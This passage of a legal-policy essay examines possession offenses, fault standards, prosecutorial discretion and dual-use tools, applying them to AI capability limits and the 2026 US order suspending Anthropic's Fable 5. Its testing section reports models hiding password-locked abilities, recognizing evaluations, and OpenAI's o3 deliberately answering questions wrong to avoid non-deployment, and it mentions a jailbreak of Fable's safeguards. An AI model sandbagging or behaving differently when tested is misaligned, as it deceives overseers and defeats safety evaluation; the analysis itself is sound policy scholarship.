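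Ashworth lists several other arguments for strict liability, including that it deters people and that those who are "skating on thin ice" have only themselves to blame if they fall through. He replies that the defendant also has something serious at stake, because a conviction carries public censure that he may not deserve. Simons (1997) observes that strict liability looks like simply punishing the blameless on any view that ties punishment to desert. Ashworth adds that defenders of strict liability must show why a negligence requirement, such as proof that the holder had reasonable grounds to suspect, would not be enough.

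The English cases give some support to his challenge. In both *Zahid* and *Gregory*, the trial judge held a separate hearing before sentencing to decide whether to believe the defendant. Both judges rejected the defendant's story, and the judge in *Gregory* was sure it was false. If courts can expose such lies at sentencing, they can probably do so at trial. Parliament also allowed a defense of ignorance for convertible imitation guns, which the Court of Appeal regards as no less in need of control.

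Deterrence also fails when the holder can do nothing differently. In a 1963 decision that Lord Reid quoted in *Warner*, the Privy Council wrote that there must be something the accused can do, such as supervising or inspecting, that will help people obey the law, and that otherwise the only result of strict liability is to find "a luckless victim". A longer sentence will not make someone take his flashlight apart if he has no reason to suspect it is anything else.

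Strict liability is easier to defend for businesses than for ordinary people. Lord Reid thought it fair to expect anyone who enters a business to be as capable as a reasonable person in that trade, but he would not have judged the public by what a reasonable person would have known. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Justifications for encroachments* cites government guidance that allows liability without fault where people have notice that they must guard against breaches. Wong (2024), in *Justifications for Imposing Strict and Absolute Criminal Liability*, accepts that removing the fault requirement can sometimes be justified, but would let courts read in a "halfway house" defense to limit the unfairness.

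The type of penalty also matters. Ashworth quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought strict liability much more repugnant when it leads to prison rather than a fine, because prison has come to symbolize condemnation. *Criminal Law Liability* recounts that Canada's Supreme Court struck down a British Columbia law that made driving with a suspended license an absolute liability offense with a mandatory jail term.

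### What a developer can know about a model

A developer's ignorance most resembles that of Staples or Williams. The developer knows that it has a model, but may not have found all of the model's features. Under the *Warner* rules, this would be a mistake about quality, which would not be an excuse.

Williams's expert found the hidden gun by opening the case. Developers cannot do the same with a model, so they give it tasks and watch what it does. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that it did not succeed on those attempts, with those instructions and tools.

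Whether testers discover a capability can depend even on how many times they try. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a working cyberattack on each independent try, testers who try 20 times have an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Poor prompts can hide an ability too. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether the usual methods could bring it out without the password. Better prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only further training recovered the most thoroughly hidden ability. Developers don't normally hide abilities on purpose, but the experiment shows that a model can have an ability that prompting alone does not reveal.

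Testers may also lack the right software. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, reported in December 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles on the ARC-AGI-2 test. The startup Poetiq raised the score to 54% without retraining the model, by writing software that made it check and refine its answers. The cost per puzzle rose from under $1 to about $31. Jackson and colleagues therefore prefer to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. A developer can do this for the system it sells, but cannot test the systems that others will later build around the model. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can also retrain the model.

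Some models also notice that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

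Besides recognizing tests, models sometimes underperform on them. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research described a test in which OpenAI's o3 read that a model would not be deployed if it scored too well in chemistry, and then deliberately answered some questions wrong. A capability limit creates the same situation, because a high score would prevent the model's release.

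Tests can also overstate abilities, for example when the questions were in the model's training data. That error leads to unnecessary restrictions, whereas the errors described above make a developer think a dangerous model is safe.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, another ARC Prize test, measures whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

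Solving these puzzles is not dangerous, but suppose the score measured a dangerous ability and a law banned releasing any model that scored 80% or more. GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal on the standard setup and illegal on the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would also be legal on the standard setup, where it scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Lowering the limit to 75% on the standard setup would ban Fable and allow Astra, although only Astra is known to have reached 100%.

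OpenAI could not plead ignorance of the facts, because both of its scores were published. It would instead complain that the law did not specify which score counts. But the case would be different if the company had run only the standard test before release and an outside engineer had built the adapted setup a month later. Under strict liability, the company would have broken the law on the day of release, even though the only score at the time was 70.3%. If the law required actual knowledge, the company would be innocent until it learned of the higher score. If the law required reasonable care, liability would depend on whether a careful developer would have tried a better setup before release. A court could fairly expect that of a company that sells its models for use with such software.

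English gun law offers a way to draft around the problem. An imitation gun counts as readily convertible only if someone without special skill could convert it with tools commonly used for home repairs. LCCSA's *R v William Bewley* (2012), a case note from an association of London defense solicitors, describes a court applying this limit to a starting pistol. Experts had made the pistol fire a pellet, but the court held that it was not a prohibited firearm because making it fire took special skill or uncommon tools.

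A capability limit could similarly count any score that a competent engineer could get from a model with a stated amount of time and computing power. Developers would then know how thoroughly they had to test. These amounts would need regular revision, since techniques improve and computing gets cheaper. Fixing a single test setup in law would be simpler and give clearer notice, but it would miss a model like GPT-6.2 Astra in this example.

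### Safeguards without proof

Companies have already had to act without knowing whether a model had reached a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards designed for models that could substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The company had not determined that the model could do this, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it.

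OpenAI made a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as if it had that capability and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

Both companies in effect applied a reverse burden to themselves by treating the model as dangerous until they could show otherwise. As with the European presumption of systemic risk, failing to show this led to extra precautions, not punishment. The approach also suits the evidence, because a model's failure on a test proves little about what it can do. If the same rule were used as a ban, as in the red-lines proposal, it could keep many harmless models off the market.

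Precautions of this kind should not count as admissions. If prosecutors could cite a company's safeguards as proof that it knew its model was dangerous, lawyers would advise companies not to add any until they were certain of the danger. Similarly, American evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove the owner's negligence.

### Fault standards for developers

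The three main standards differ most in how they treat developers who did not check what their model could do, or who checked and missed something. In the table, each developer has released a model that later proved to be above a legal limit.

| What the developer did before release | Actual knowledge | Failure to take reasonable care | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a test result above the limit | Liable | Liable | Liable |
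| Suspected the ability and avoided testing for it | Usually liable, for deliberately shutting its eyes | Liable | Liable |
| Never thought of testing | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Tested carefully and missed the ability | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

An actual-knowledge standard is the fairest to individuals, and it follows *Staples*. Applied to companies, however, it rewards ignorance. A laboratory that tests thoroughly may find something that exposes it to prosecution, while one that runs a few weak tests avoids that risk. The rule against willful blindness helps only if prosecutors can show that somebody had a suspicion. Knowledge can also be spread across a company, so that the team that saw a worrying result never discussed it with the executive who approved the release.

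A reasonable-care standard removes the incentive to avoid testing. It also resembles a test that British courts already apply to a serious offense. According to a 2018 textbook update from Oxford University Press, the UK Supreme Court decided that people who sent money that might fund terrorism could be guilty if they had reasonable cause to suspect this, even if they did not actually suspect it. The court did not regard this as strict liability, because the accused's state of mind still mattered.

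Nobody has settled what careful testing of an AI model involves. The European code of practice calls for AI developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but as Jackson and colleagues note, there is no agreement on what that means. A developer might do what seemed sensible and learn at trial that a jury expected more. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing minimum test procedures and protecting developers who follow them and report the results honestly. For open-weight models, the procedures could include a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran in 2025. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks to see what an attacker might achieve.

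Strict liability gives developers the greatest incentive to keep looking for hidden abilities, and a large company can usually do more to find them, which answers part of the Privy Council's objection. But punishing a company for an ability that only later software brings out would still punish a luckless victim. Strict liability makes more sense for orders that correct a problem without condemning anyone, such as a duty to withdraw a model or add safeguards once its ability comes to light.

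The standard of fault can therefore vary with the consequence. Regulators should be able to order a correction without proof of fault, and careless testing could be enough for a civil fine. Prison should require proof that a particular person knew of the ability, or suspected it and chose not to find out.

People who download models need more protection than developers do. A student who installs an open-weight coding assistant has no laboratory and relies on the developer's description of the model. English gun law would treat her like the men with the flashlight, because she knew she had the model and was mistaken only about what it could do. The *Warner* rule about opening parcels would not suit her either, because if she opened the file she would see only billions of numbers. If a legislature ever made it a crime to possess such models, it should require proof that the holder knew of the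 prohibited ability, because most holders could not fulfill a duty to investigate.

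## Discretion in choosing whom to prosecute or restrict

Requiring proof that a holder knew about a prohibited ability protects her only if prosecutors have to prove it at trial. Well over 90% of convictions in American courts come from guilty pleas, so much depends on whom officials decide to charge and what they threaten. A broader offense gives them more people to choose from.

### From vagrancy to possession

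For centuries, vagrancy laws gave officials this choice. The Jacksonville, Florida, ordinance that the Supreme Court struck down in 1972 covered "rogues and vagabonds," "habitual loafers" and people who strolled about with no lawful purpose. According to an 1886 treatise that Dubber quotes, detectives would arrest a stranger who looked like a criminal and charge him with vagrancy, because the accused had to disprove that charge. The magistrate would then threaten him with jail unless he left town within 24 hours.

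After the Civil War, Southern legislatures passed openly racial codes. Federal authorities soon voided most of them, but the vagrancy statutes survived because their wording did not mention race. An Alabama planter and politician later acknowledged that the vagrants the legislators had in mind were black plantation workers.

Courts began to strike down vagrancy laws in the 1960s, and Dubber argues that possession offenses took their place. Police can find a prohibited thing in a home or a car, whereas vagrancy happened in public. Possession also carries far longer sentences than vagrancy did. Courts have little to object to in a possession statute, since it describes neither a type of person nor any innocent activity such as strolling.

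In 1998, New York's 153 possession offenses led to more than 100,000 arrests and one in five of the state's prison and jail sentences. Nationwide, drug possession alone led to over 1.2 million arrests that year. FBI estimates imply about 1.35 million such arrests in 2019, even though several states had legalized marijuana by then.

These totals show that police rely heavily on possession charges, but that is only half of Dubber's thesis. The other half, that police use the charges to remove people they think dangerous or undesirable, needs evidence about whom they arrest and whom they leave alone. Many of the people in the New York figures may have been selling drugs or carrying guns to robberies.

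### Easy charges and guilty pleas

William Stuntz, an American law professor, explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) why legislators keep creating such offenses. Suppose a crime has three elements, A, B and C, and C is hard to prove. Legislators can create a new crime with only A and B, and trust prosecutors to charge only people for whom C is also true. Or they can replace C with D, which often accompanies C and is easier to prove. For example, selling drugs is hard to prove without a buyer who will testify, but prosecutors can prove possession of more than a set weight by having the seized drugs weighed.

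Prosecutors can then charge the crime that is easier to prove instead of the harder one. Charles Apprendi fired several rifle shots into a black family's home in New Jersey. He pleaded guilty to three counts of possession, and the state sentenced him on those. A terrorism investigation of Ali Hemani's family ended in a gun charge.

An example with invented figures shows how an easily proved charge produces a guilty plea. Police stop a man with lock-picks near a burgled shop. Prosecutors have a 30% chance of convicting him of burglary, which would mean four years in prison, so his expected sentence at trial is about 14 months. If he cares only about expected time in prison, he should refuse a plea offer of 18 months. Prosecutors then add a charge of possessing burglars' tools, with a 95% chance of conviction and a two-year sentence that would run alongside any sentence for burglary. His expected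 sentence rises to about 30 months, so he should now accept the same offer.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not he broke into the shop. If he cannot afford bail, he has another reason to accept, because he would otherwise wait in jail for his trial.

Brown reports that, by Stuntz's count, Virginia's code grew from 170 offenses to 495 over 150 years and Massachusetts's from 214 to 535, giving prosecutors more charges to choose from. Stuntz warned of a world in which "the law on the books makes everyone a felon." Brown replies that excessive criminal law has little to do with heavy plea bargaining, racial disparities or high incarceration.

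However, Stuntz's mechanism does not depend on the silly laws that prosecutors ignore, since a popular offense that is easy to prove gives them even more power to extract a plea. Brown also counts on voters to restrain state prosecutors, most of whom are elected, but elections are a weak check when those arrested are a minority and most voters don't mind the arrests.

### New York's gravity knives

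New York's ban on gravity knives is a well-documented example of uneven enforcement. A gravity knife's blade opens by gravity or centrifugal force and then locks in place. The state banned switchblades in 1954, then added gravity knives in 1958 because legislators saw them as the replacement. Decades later, New York City police were applying the ban to ordinary folding work knives that an officer could flick open with one hand. The state's highest court ruled in 2016 that prosecutors had to show that the accused knew he had a knife, but not that he knew it would open this way.

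The Village Voice, a New York newspaper, estimated in 2014 that there had been as many as 60,000 gravity-knife prosecutions in about ten years. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, reported that more than 80% of its clients facing the charge in late 2015 were black or Hispanic. That percentage is weak evidence of bias by itself, since most of Legal Aid's clients are black or Hispanic whatever the charge.

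Stores across the city sold the same knives. In 2010, several retailers, including Home Depot, avoided prosecution by agreeing with the Manhattan district attorney to give up a total of about $1.9 million and change what they sold, while police went on arresting people who carried the knives.

In March 2019, a federal judge held that New York's gravity knife ban was too vague to apply to Joseph Cracco, a cook whose knife the arresting officer had opened only after several attempts. Whether a knife was legal depended partly on who tried to flick it open. The governor, who had vetoed two earlier repeal bills, signed a third that May.

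The gravity-knife law was public, but enforcement was still uneven. So many people carried such knives that the law did little to determine who would be arrested.

### Why narrow rules invite evasion

In *The Upside of Overbreadth*, Buell (2008) argues against narrowing rules to limit discretion, because lawmakers sometimes cannot reach conduct that deserves punishment without also reaching some that does not. The problem is worst when the people they target have money to spend on adapting their behavior to stay just outside the rule. Lawmakers then widen the rule, and the cycle repeats. Because cutting such rules back would let too many guilty people escape, Buell would control the excess through fault requirements, redesigned enforcement institutions and changes in sentencing.

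New York banned switchblades and then gravity knives, which is a small example of the cycle. But the cooks and electricians whom police later stopped with folding knives were not spending money to evade the law, so the argument gives little support to broad offenses that police enforce mostly on the street.

The argument for discretion is stronger for AI developers, who have the money, lawyers and engineers to get around precise limits. If a limit applies at 10²⁶ training operations, a company can stop at 9 × 10²⁵. If the limit is a score on a published test, a company can train a model to do badly on that test, or move the dangerous ability into the software around the model. Regulators therefore have good reason to keep some room for judgment. By Buell's argument, they then also need institutions that use that judgment well, which the US government lacked when it had to act in June 2026.

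### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected within a week that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

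According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

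The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for some export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires. Officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Because willfully violating export controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, the department in effect created a criminal prohibition for one company in one evening.

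The restriction fit the export rules poorly. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the department had cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but had restricted foreign nationals from every country. The department had also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. A person who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of the technology. Fable's users would not be possessors under the *Henderson* test either, since Anthropic kept control of the model.

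#### Two accounts of the risk

Both sides agreed that somebody had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards, but disagreed about how much it mattered.

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's account, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

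Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two more weeks of testing, it acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a model.

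Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though anyone with the prompts could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order prevented almost no misuse, because an attacker could have used another model. The government could reasonably have answered that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from one of the strongest hacking tools in existence, and even a small hole in them might be the first of several. Anthropic said the jailbreak had worked only on requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic blocks to leave a margin of safety. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had reason to think otherwise.

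#### Was Anthropic singled out?

When the June order came, Anthropic was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to designate it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the move "baffling" because the administration had been loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off allied governments from Mythos. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

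There is also evidence against a vendetta. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no evident reason to want Anthropic's model withdrawn. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical analysis from a liberal think tank, accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed it. The public record does not establish the officials' motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance on what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

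#### The return of the two models

On 23 June, Legion Legaltech, a company that the letter did not target, sued the government, arguing that letting people use a model remotely is not an export. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. According to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, these partners were roughly 100 vetted American institutions. Lutnick's letter also let the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic use the model again.

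The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and staff to help test them. Mythos stayed limited to the vetted institutions, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on who else could have it. Officials therefore kept some influence over access after the legal restriction ended.

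Maldonado mainly objects that private letters ended the dispute and left no published standard. Other companies could not learn what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the department. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration did not seem to know what a company would have to do before releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

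### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick wrote his second letter. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration reportedly approved a broad release on 8 July.

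The government's request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials cared about what the models could do and not only about who made them, since OpenAI is Anthropic's chief rival. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its launch. According to Sacks, Anthropic had already turned down a request, which would explain the difference. The Center for American Progress sees the request to OpenAI as an implied threat, because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor.

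The written rules arrived in August, but the public has not seen them. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on 4 August that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open-weight models and applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During a government review of up to 30 days before release, a company would limit its employees' access to the model and log who used it.

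In a second *Scoop* in September, Axios (2026) reported that officials had shown companies the final text at a meeting without letting them scan or photograph it, so the companies were relying on memory. One person familiar with the process said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean."

A secret rule favors those who have seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big companies had seen the framework in preview and open-source developers largely had not. The exclusion of open-weight models is good news for those developers, but they know of it only from press reports and cannot check its limits. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, how officials judged a model, or who the trusted partners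 were. The Center for American Progress says officials could, for example, abuse this secrecy before an election by counting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, leaving out its Democratic counterpart, and telling nobody.

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing a test of hacking ability might help attackers or let companies train their models to pass it. The June executive order classified the benchmarks for cyber capabilities for this sort of reason. The argument does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model, which would not help attackers.

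Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that federal agencies had been sued over the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project then reached an agreement with the government about releasing documents, but in November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Six months after the order against Anthropic, the government has not published a standard.

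### Many defendants and a few companies

The possession defendants Dubber describes and Anthropic both faced officials who could choose whom to pursue, but in different circumstances. Possession laws cover so many people that police cannot arrest them all. Most defendants are poor and unknown, and their cases end in plea agreements that hardly anyone reads. An unfair pattern is visible only if someone compiles the totals.

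Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and journalists report on each new release. Anthropic answered the Commerce Department in public within hours and had staff to repeat the disputed test. It was back in business in less than three weeks, and nobody went to prison. The danger to such a company is that officials will reward a friend or punish a critic, or that it will give up something it was entitled to keep because the same officials will decide about its next model. Anthropic negotiated over the June order, and someone else filed the lawsuit challenging it.

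Companies can also find better evidence of unequal treatment than individual defendants can. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that before defendants who suspect racial bias can see the prosecutors' files, they must produce some evidence that the government did not prosecute similar people of other races. A man arrested with a knife has no way to find the people with knives whom the police did not stop, but Anthropic could run the same prompts on its competitors' models and publish the results.

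Brown's reply to Stuntz does not apply here. Voters can remove a district attorney, but the officials who wrote to Anthropic were federal appointees, and Brown concedes that federal prosecutors are much less accountable than local ones. The harm also fell on people who had no say in the decision. British lawmakers noted that hospitals and researchers were using Fable when it became unavailable.

### Which safeguards answer which problem

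Critics of the June order mostly ask for published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Each would have helped Anthropic, but they would do much less for people arrested with drugs or knives, because most of those people's problems have other causes.

With published criteria, developers would know what to test for before they release a model, and those who had attended meetings with officials would lose their advantage. Outsiders could also notice when officials treat similar models differently. To limit evasion, Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed security tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The criteria have to be specific, because if the White House published only the phrase "national security risks", officials would have as much freedom as they do now.

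Written reasons matter most when officials may have the facts wrong. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so it had to guess what to fix. Maldonado proposes handling jailbreaks like ordinary software flaws. The government would describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence, give it a set time to repair the safeguards, and go further only if the repair failed. She would also require the government to show that the same ability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. That requirement would do the most to expose favoritism, because officials would have to compare the company with its rivals before acting.

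An appeal lets somebody independent check those reasons. Congress exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Appeals must also be fast, since the June order lasted 18 days and a lawsuit can take years. One model is the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor had to approve the film promptly or go to court, and carried the burden of proof there. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing model weights should have First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech.

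The same approach would suit emergencies. Officials could block a model at once, but the order would expire after, say, ten days unless a judge approved it. The judge could read classified evidence in private. Court review would not help with informal pressure like the request to OpenAI, because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal. Requiring agencies to record such requests and report them to Congress would at least show how often officials make them.

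| Problem | Published criteria | Written reasons | Quick appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot tell what the rule requires | Solve it, if specific | Help only after the event | Helps only after the event |
| Officials have the facts wrong | Little help | Let the company answer | Solves it, if the judge sees the evidence |
| Officials favor or punish particular companies | Let outsiders compare cases | Help, if officials must explain why they spared similar models | Helps, if the judge can consider motive |
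| The offense covers a great many harmless people | No help | No help | Little help |
| Defendants plead guilty to avoid a worse charge | No help | No help | Little help, since a plea usually gives up the right |

The last two rows describe possession offenses. Their remedies are the ones Buell recommends, such as requiring proof of harmful intent, which would have spared the cook with the folding knife, and narrowing the gap between sentences after a plea and after a trial. Police could also publish figures on whom they stop and charge.

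The criticisms in those two rows would also apply to AI if a legislature made it a crime to keep a powerful open-weight model. Tens of thousands of people might have a copy on an old laptop, most of them without any bad purpose. Police would not look for every copy, but would find them while searching computers for something else. Prosecutors who could not prove the original suspicion would then have an easy charge to offer instead.

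## Tools and materials that have lawful uses

Most people with an old open-weight model on a laptop would have had a good reason to download it. Glass pipes, password crackers, bomb-making manuals and anthrax are also *dual-use*, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. To protect legitimate users, legislators have defined the banned item by its design, required proof of a harmful purpose, allowed a defense of reasonable excuse, or exempted approved people and projects. Each method protects some innocent holders but not others.

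### Defining a thing by its design

In 1978, the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." The license cost $150, and sellers had to record each buyer's name and address in a register that police could inspect. A local shop called Flipside sold records, jewelry and pipes. When its owner asked which items the ordinance covered, the village attorney advised him to clear a section of the store "for his protection." He removed the water pipes and rolling papers, but also key chains, earrings and glove stretchers, and Flipside then sued.

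In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the ordinance. Justice Marshall read "designed for use" as referring to the features a manufacturer gives an item. On this reading, the phrase covers items used mainly with illegal drugs because of how they are built, but not ordinary pipes. Flipside sold roach clips, which hold the last of a marijuana cigarette, and the police chief testified that he had never seen one used for anything else. Because the ordinance clearly covered some of its stock, the shop could not have the whole law struck down as vague.

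Flipside also objected that the ordinance would hamper innocent uses. Marshall gave this little weight because the right to buy and sell smoking accessories has only minimal constitutional protection, and regulating things with some lawful uses is not an irrational way to discourage drug use. The U.S. Constitution therefore gives owners of dual-use objects little protection unless a specific right, such as free speech, covers the object.

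The decision left two practical problems. The attorney who drafted the ordinance, the village president and the police chief were confused about whether it covered certain items, and relied on individual officers' judgment. The justices accepted that this created a real risk of unfair enforcement but declined to rule on it before a prosecution. The license was also close to a ban, because the lower court had observed that "few retailers are willing to brand themselves as sellers of drug paraphernalia," and few customers would sign a police register.

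Congress used similar wording in 1986 when it banned the sale of drug paraphernalia by mail or across state lines. The statute covers items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, lists 15 examples, and exempts items traditionally used with tobacco. In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Lana Acty, who sold bongs, scales and "Coke Kits" at her Iowa shop. The Court held that whether an item is paraphernalia depends on its likely use, not on what the seller wants. It also read a fault requirement into the statute, so prosecutors must prove the seller knew that customers in general were likely to use the item with drugs. They don't have to prove she wanted customers to do so, because the Court reasoned that a seller wants to sell her goods and is indifferent to how they are used.

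This works for bongs, whose only other uses are contrived, such as holding flowers. It works much less well for scales, razor blades and mirrors. The Court admitted that these "may raise more serious concerns" but did not resolve them, because Acty's shop was plainly a drug-accessory store. In a footnote, it suggested that razor blades in a particular store could count as paraphernalia because of how the store displayed them. Justice Antonin Scalia would have gone further. In his view, a druggist who explained how to take cocaine through a drinking straw he was selling would turn the straw into paraphernalia. When an item has many uses, its design no longer shows what it is for, so courts look at the seller's behavior.

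A design test can also prohibit things that reduce harm. The Drug Enforcement Administration's model law, the basis for the federal statute and many state ones, covers equipment for testing the purity of drugs. Paper strips that detect fentanyl, a powerful opioid that dealers mix into other drugs, fit that description. They were illegal paraphernalia in many states until legislators exempted them.

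For AI, the technique suits models built or modified for one bad purpose. Britain's offense of possessing an AI model made for child abuse images uses it. A chatbot such as WormGPT would also fall within the Hoffman Estates wording, if only because its seller advertised it to criminals in 2023. A general-purpose model is more like the razor blade. The same weights can help either a bank or a thief find a flaw in the bank's software, and the way they were built doesn't show which use is intended.

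### Requiring a harmful purpose

Attackers and defenders of computer systems often need the same programs. A system administrator can use a password cracker to find employees' weak passwords, and so can an intruder. Lawmakers who ban hacking tools have therefore usually based the ban on the tool's purpose or its holder's intent.

Many countries model their laws on Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. It requires members to criminalize making, selling or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" to commit computer crimes, if the person intends it to be used for one. It does not cover authorized testing or protection of a computer system. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able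 to prove that a program met this test. They also rejected covering every program that criminals could use. Countries may opt out of most of the article, including the possession offense.

The United Kingdom kept the intent requirement but dropped the design test. Section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act, added in 2006, applies to "any article," including a program or data. A person commits an offense by making or supplying an article that they intend someone to use in a computer crime, or by obtaining one to commit such a crime themselves. The maximum sentence is two years. Possession alone is not an offense under this section, so a researcher can keep a library of viruses to study. Andrew Ashworth, who accepts possession offenses that require proof of a further intent, would probably have few objections to this section.

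His objections would apply more strongly to suppliers. Section 3A also covers anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer crime. Suppose a developer puts a password cracker online and one user in 100 is a criminal. Any given copy is 99% likely to go to an honest user, but if the developer gives out 500 copies, the chance that at least one goes to a criminal is also over 99%. The section does not specify which of these probabilities matters. Under their guidance, prosecutors consider whether the tool has a wide legitimate market and whether it was developed mainly for crime. This brings back the design test, but leaves it to prosecutors' discretion.

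Germany worded its rule differently, and it caused more alarm. Section 202c of its Criminal Code, in force since 2007, punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an offense." This wording is a problem because a program has no purpose apart from those of the people who write and use it. To make this point, a trade magazine reported the federal government's own information security office to prosecutors for directing the public to a password cracker, but the prosecutors declined to act.

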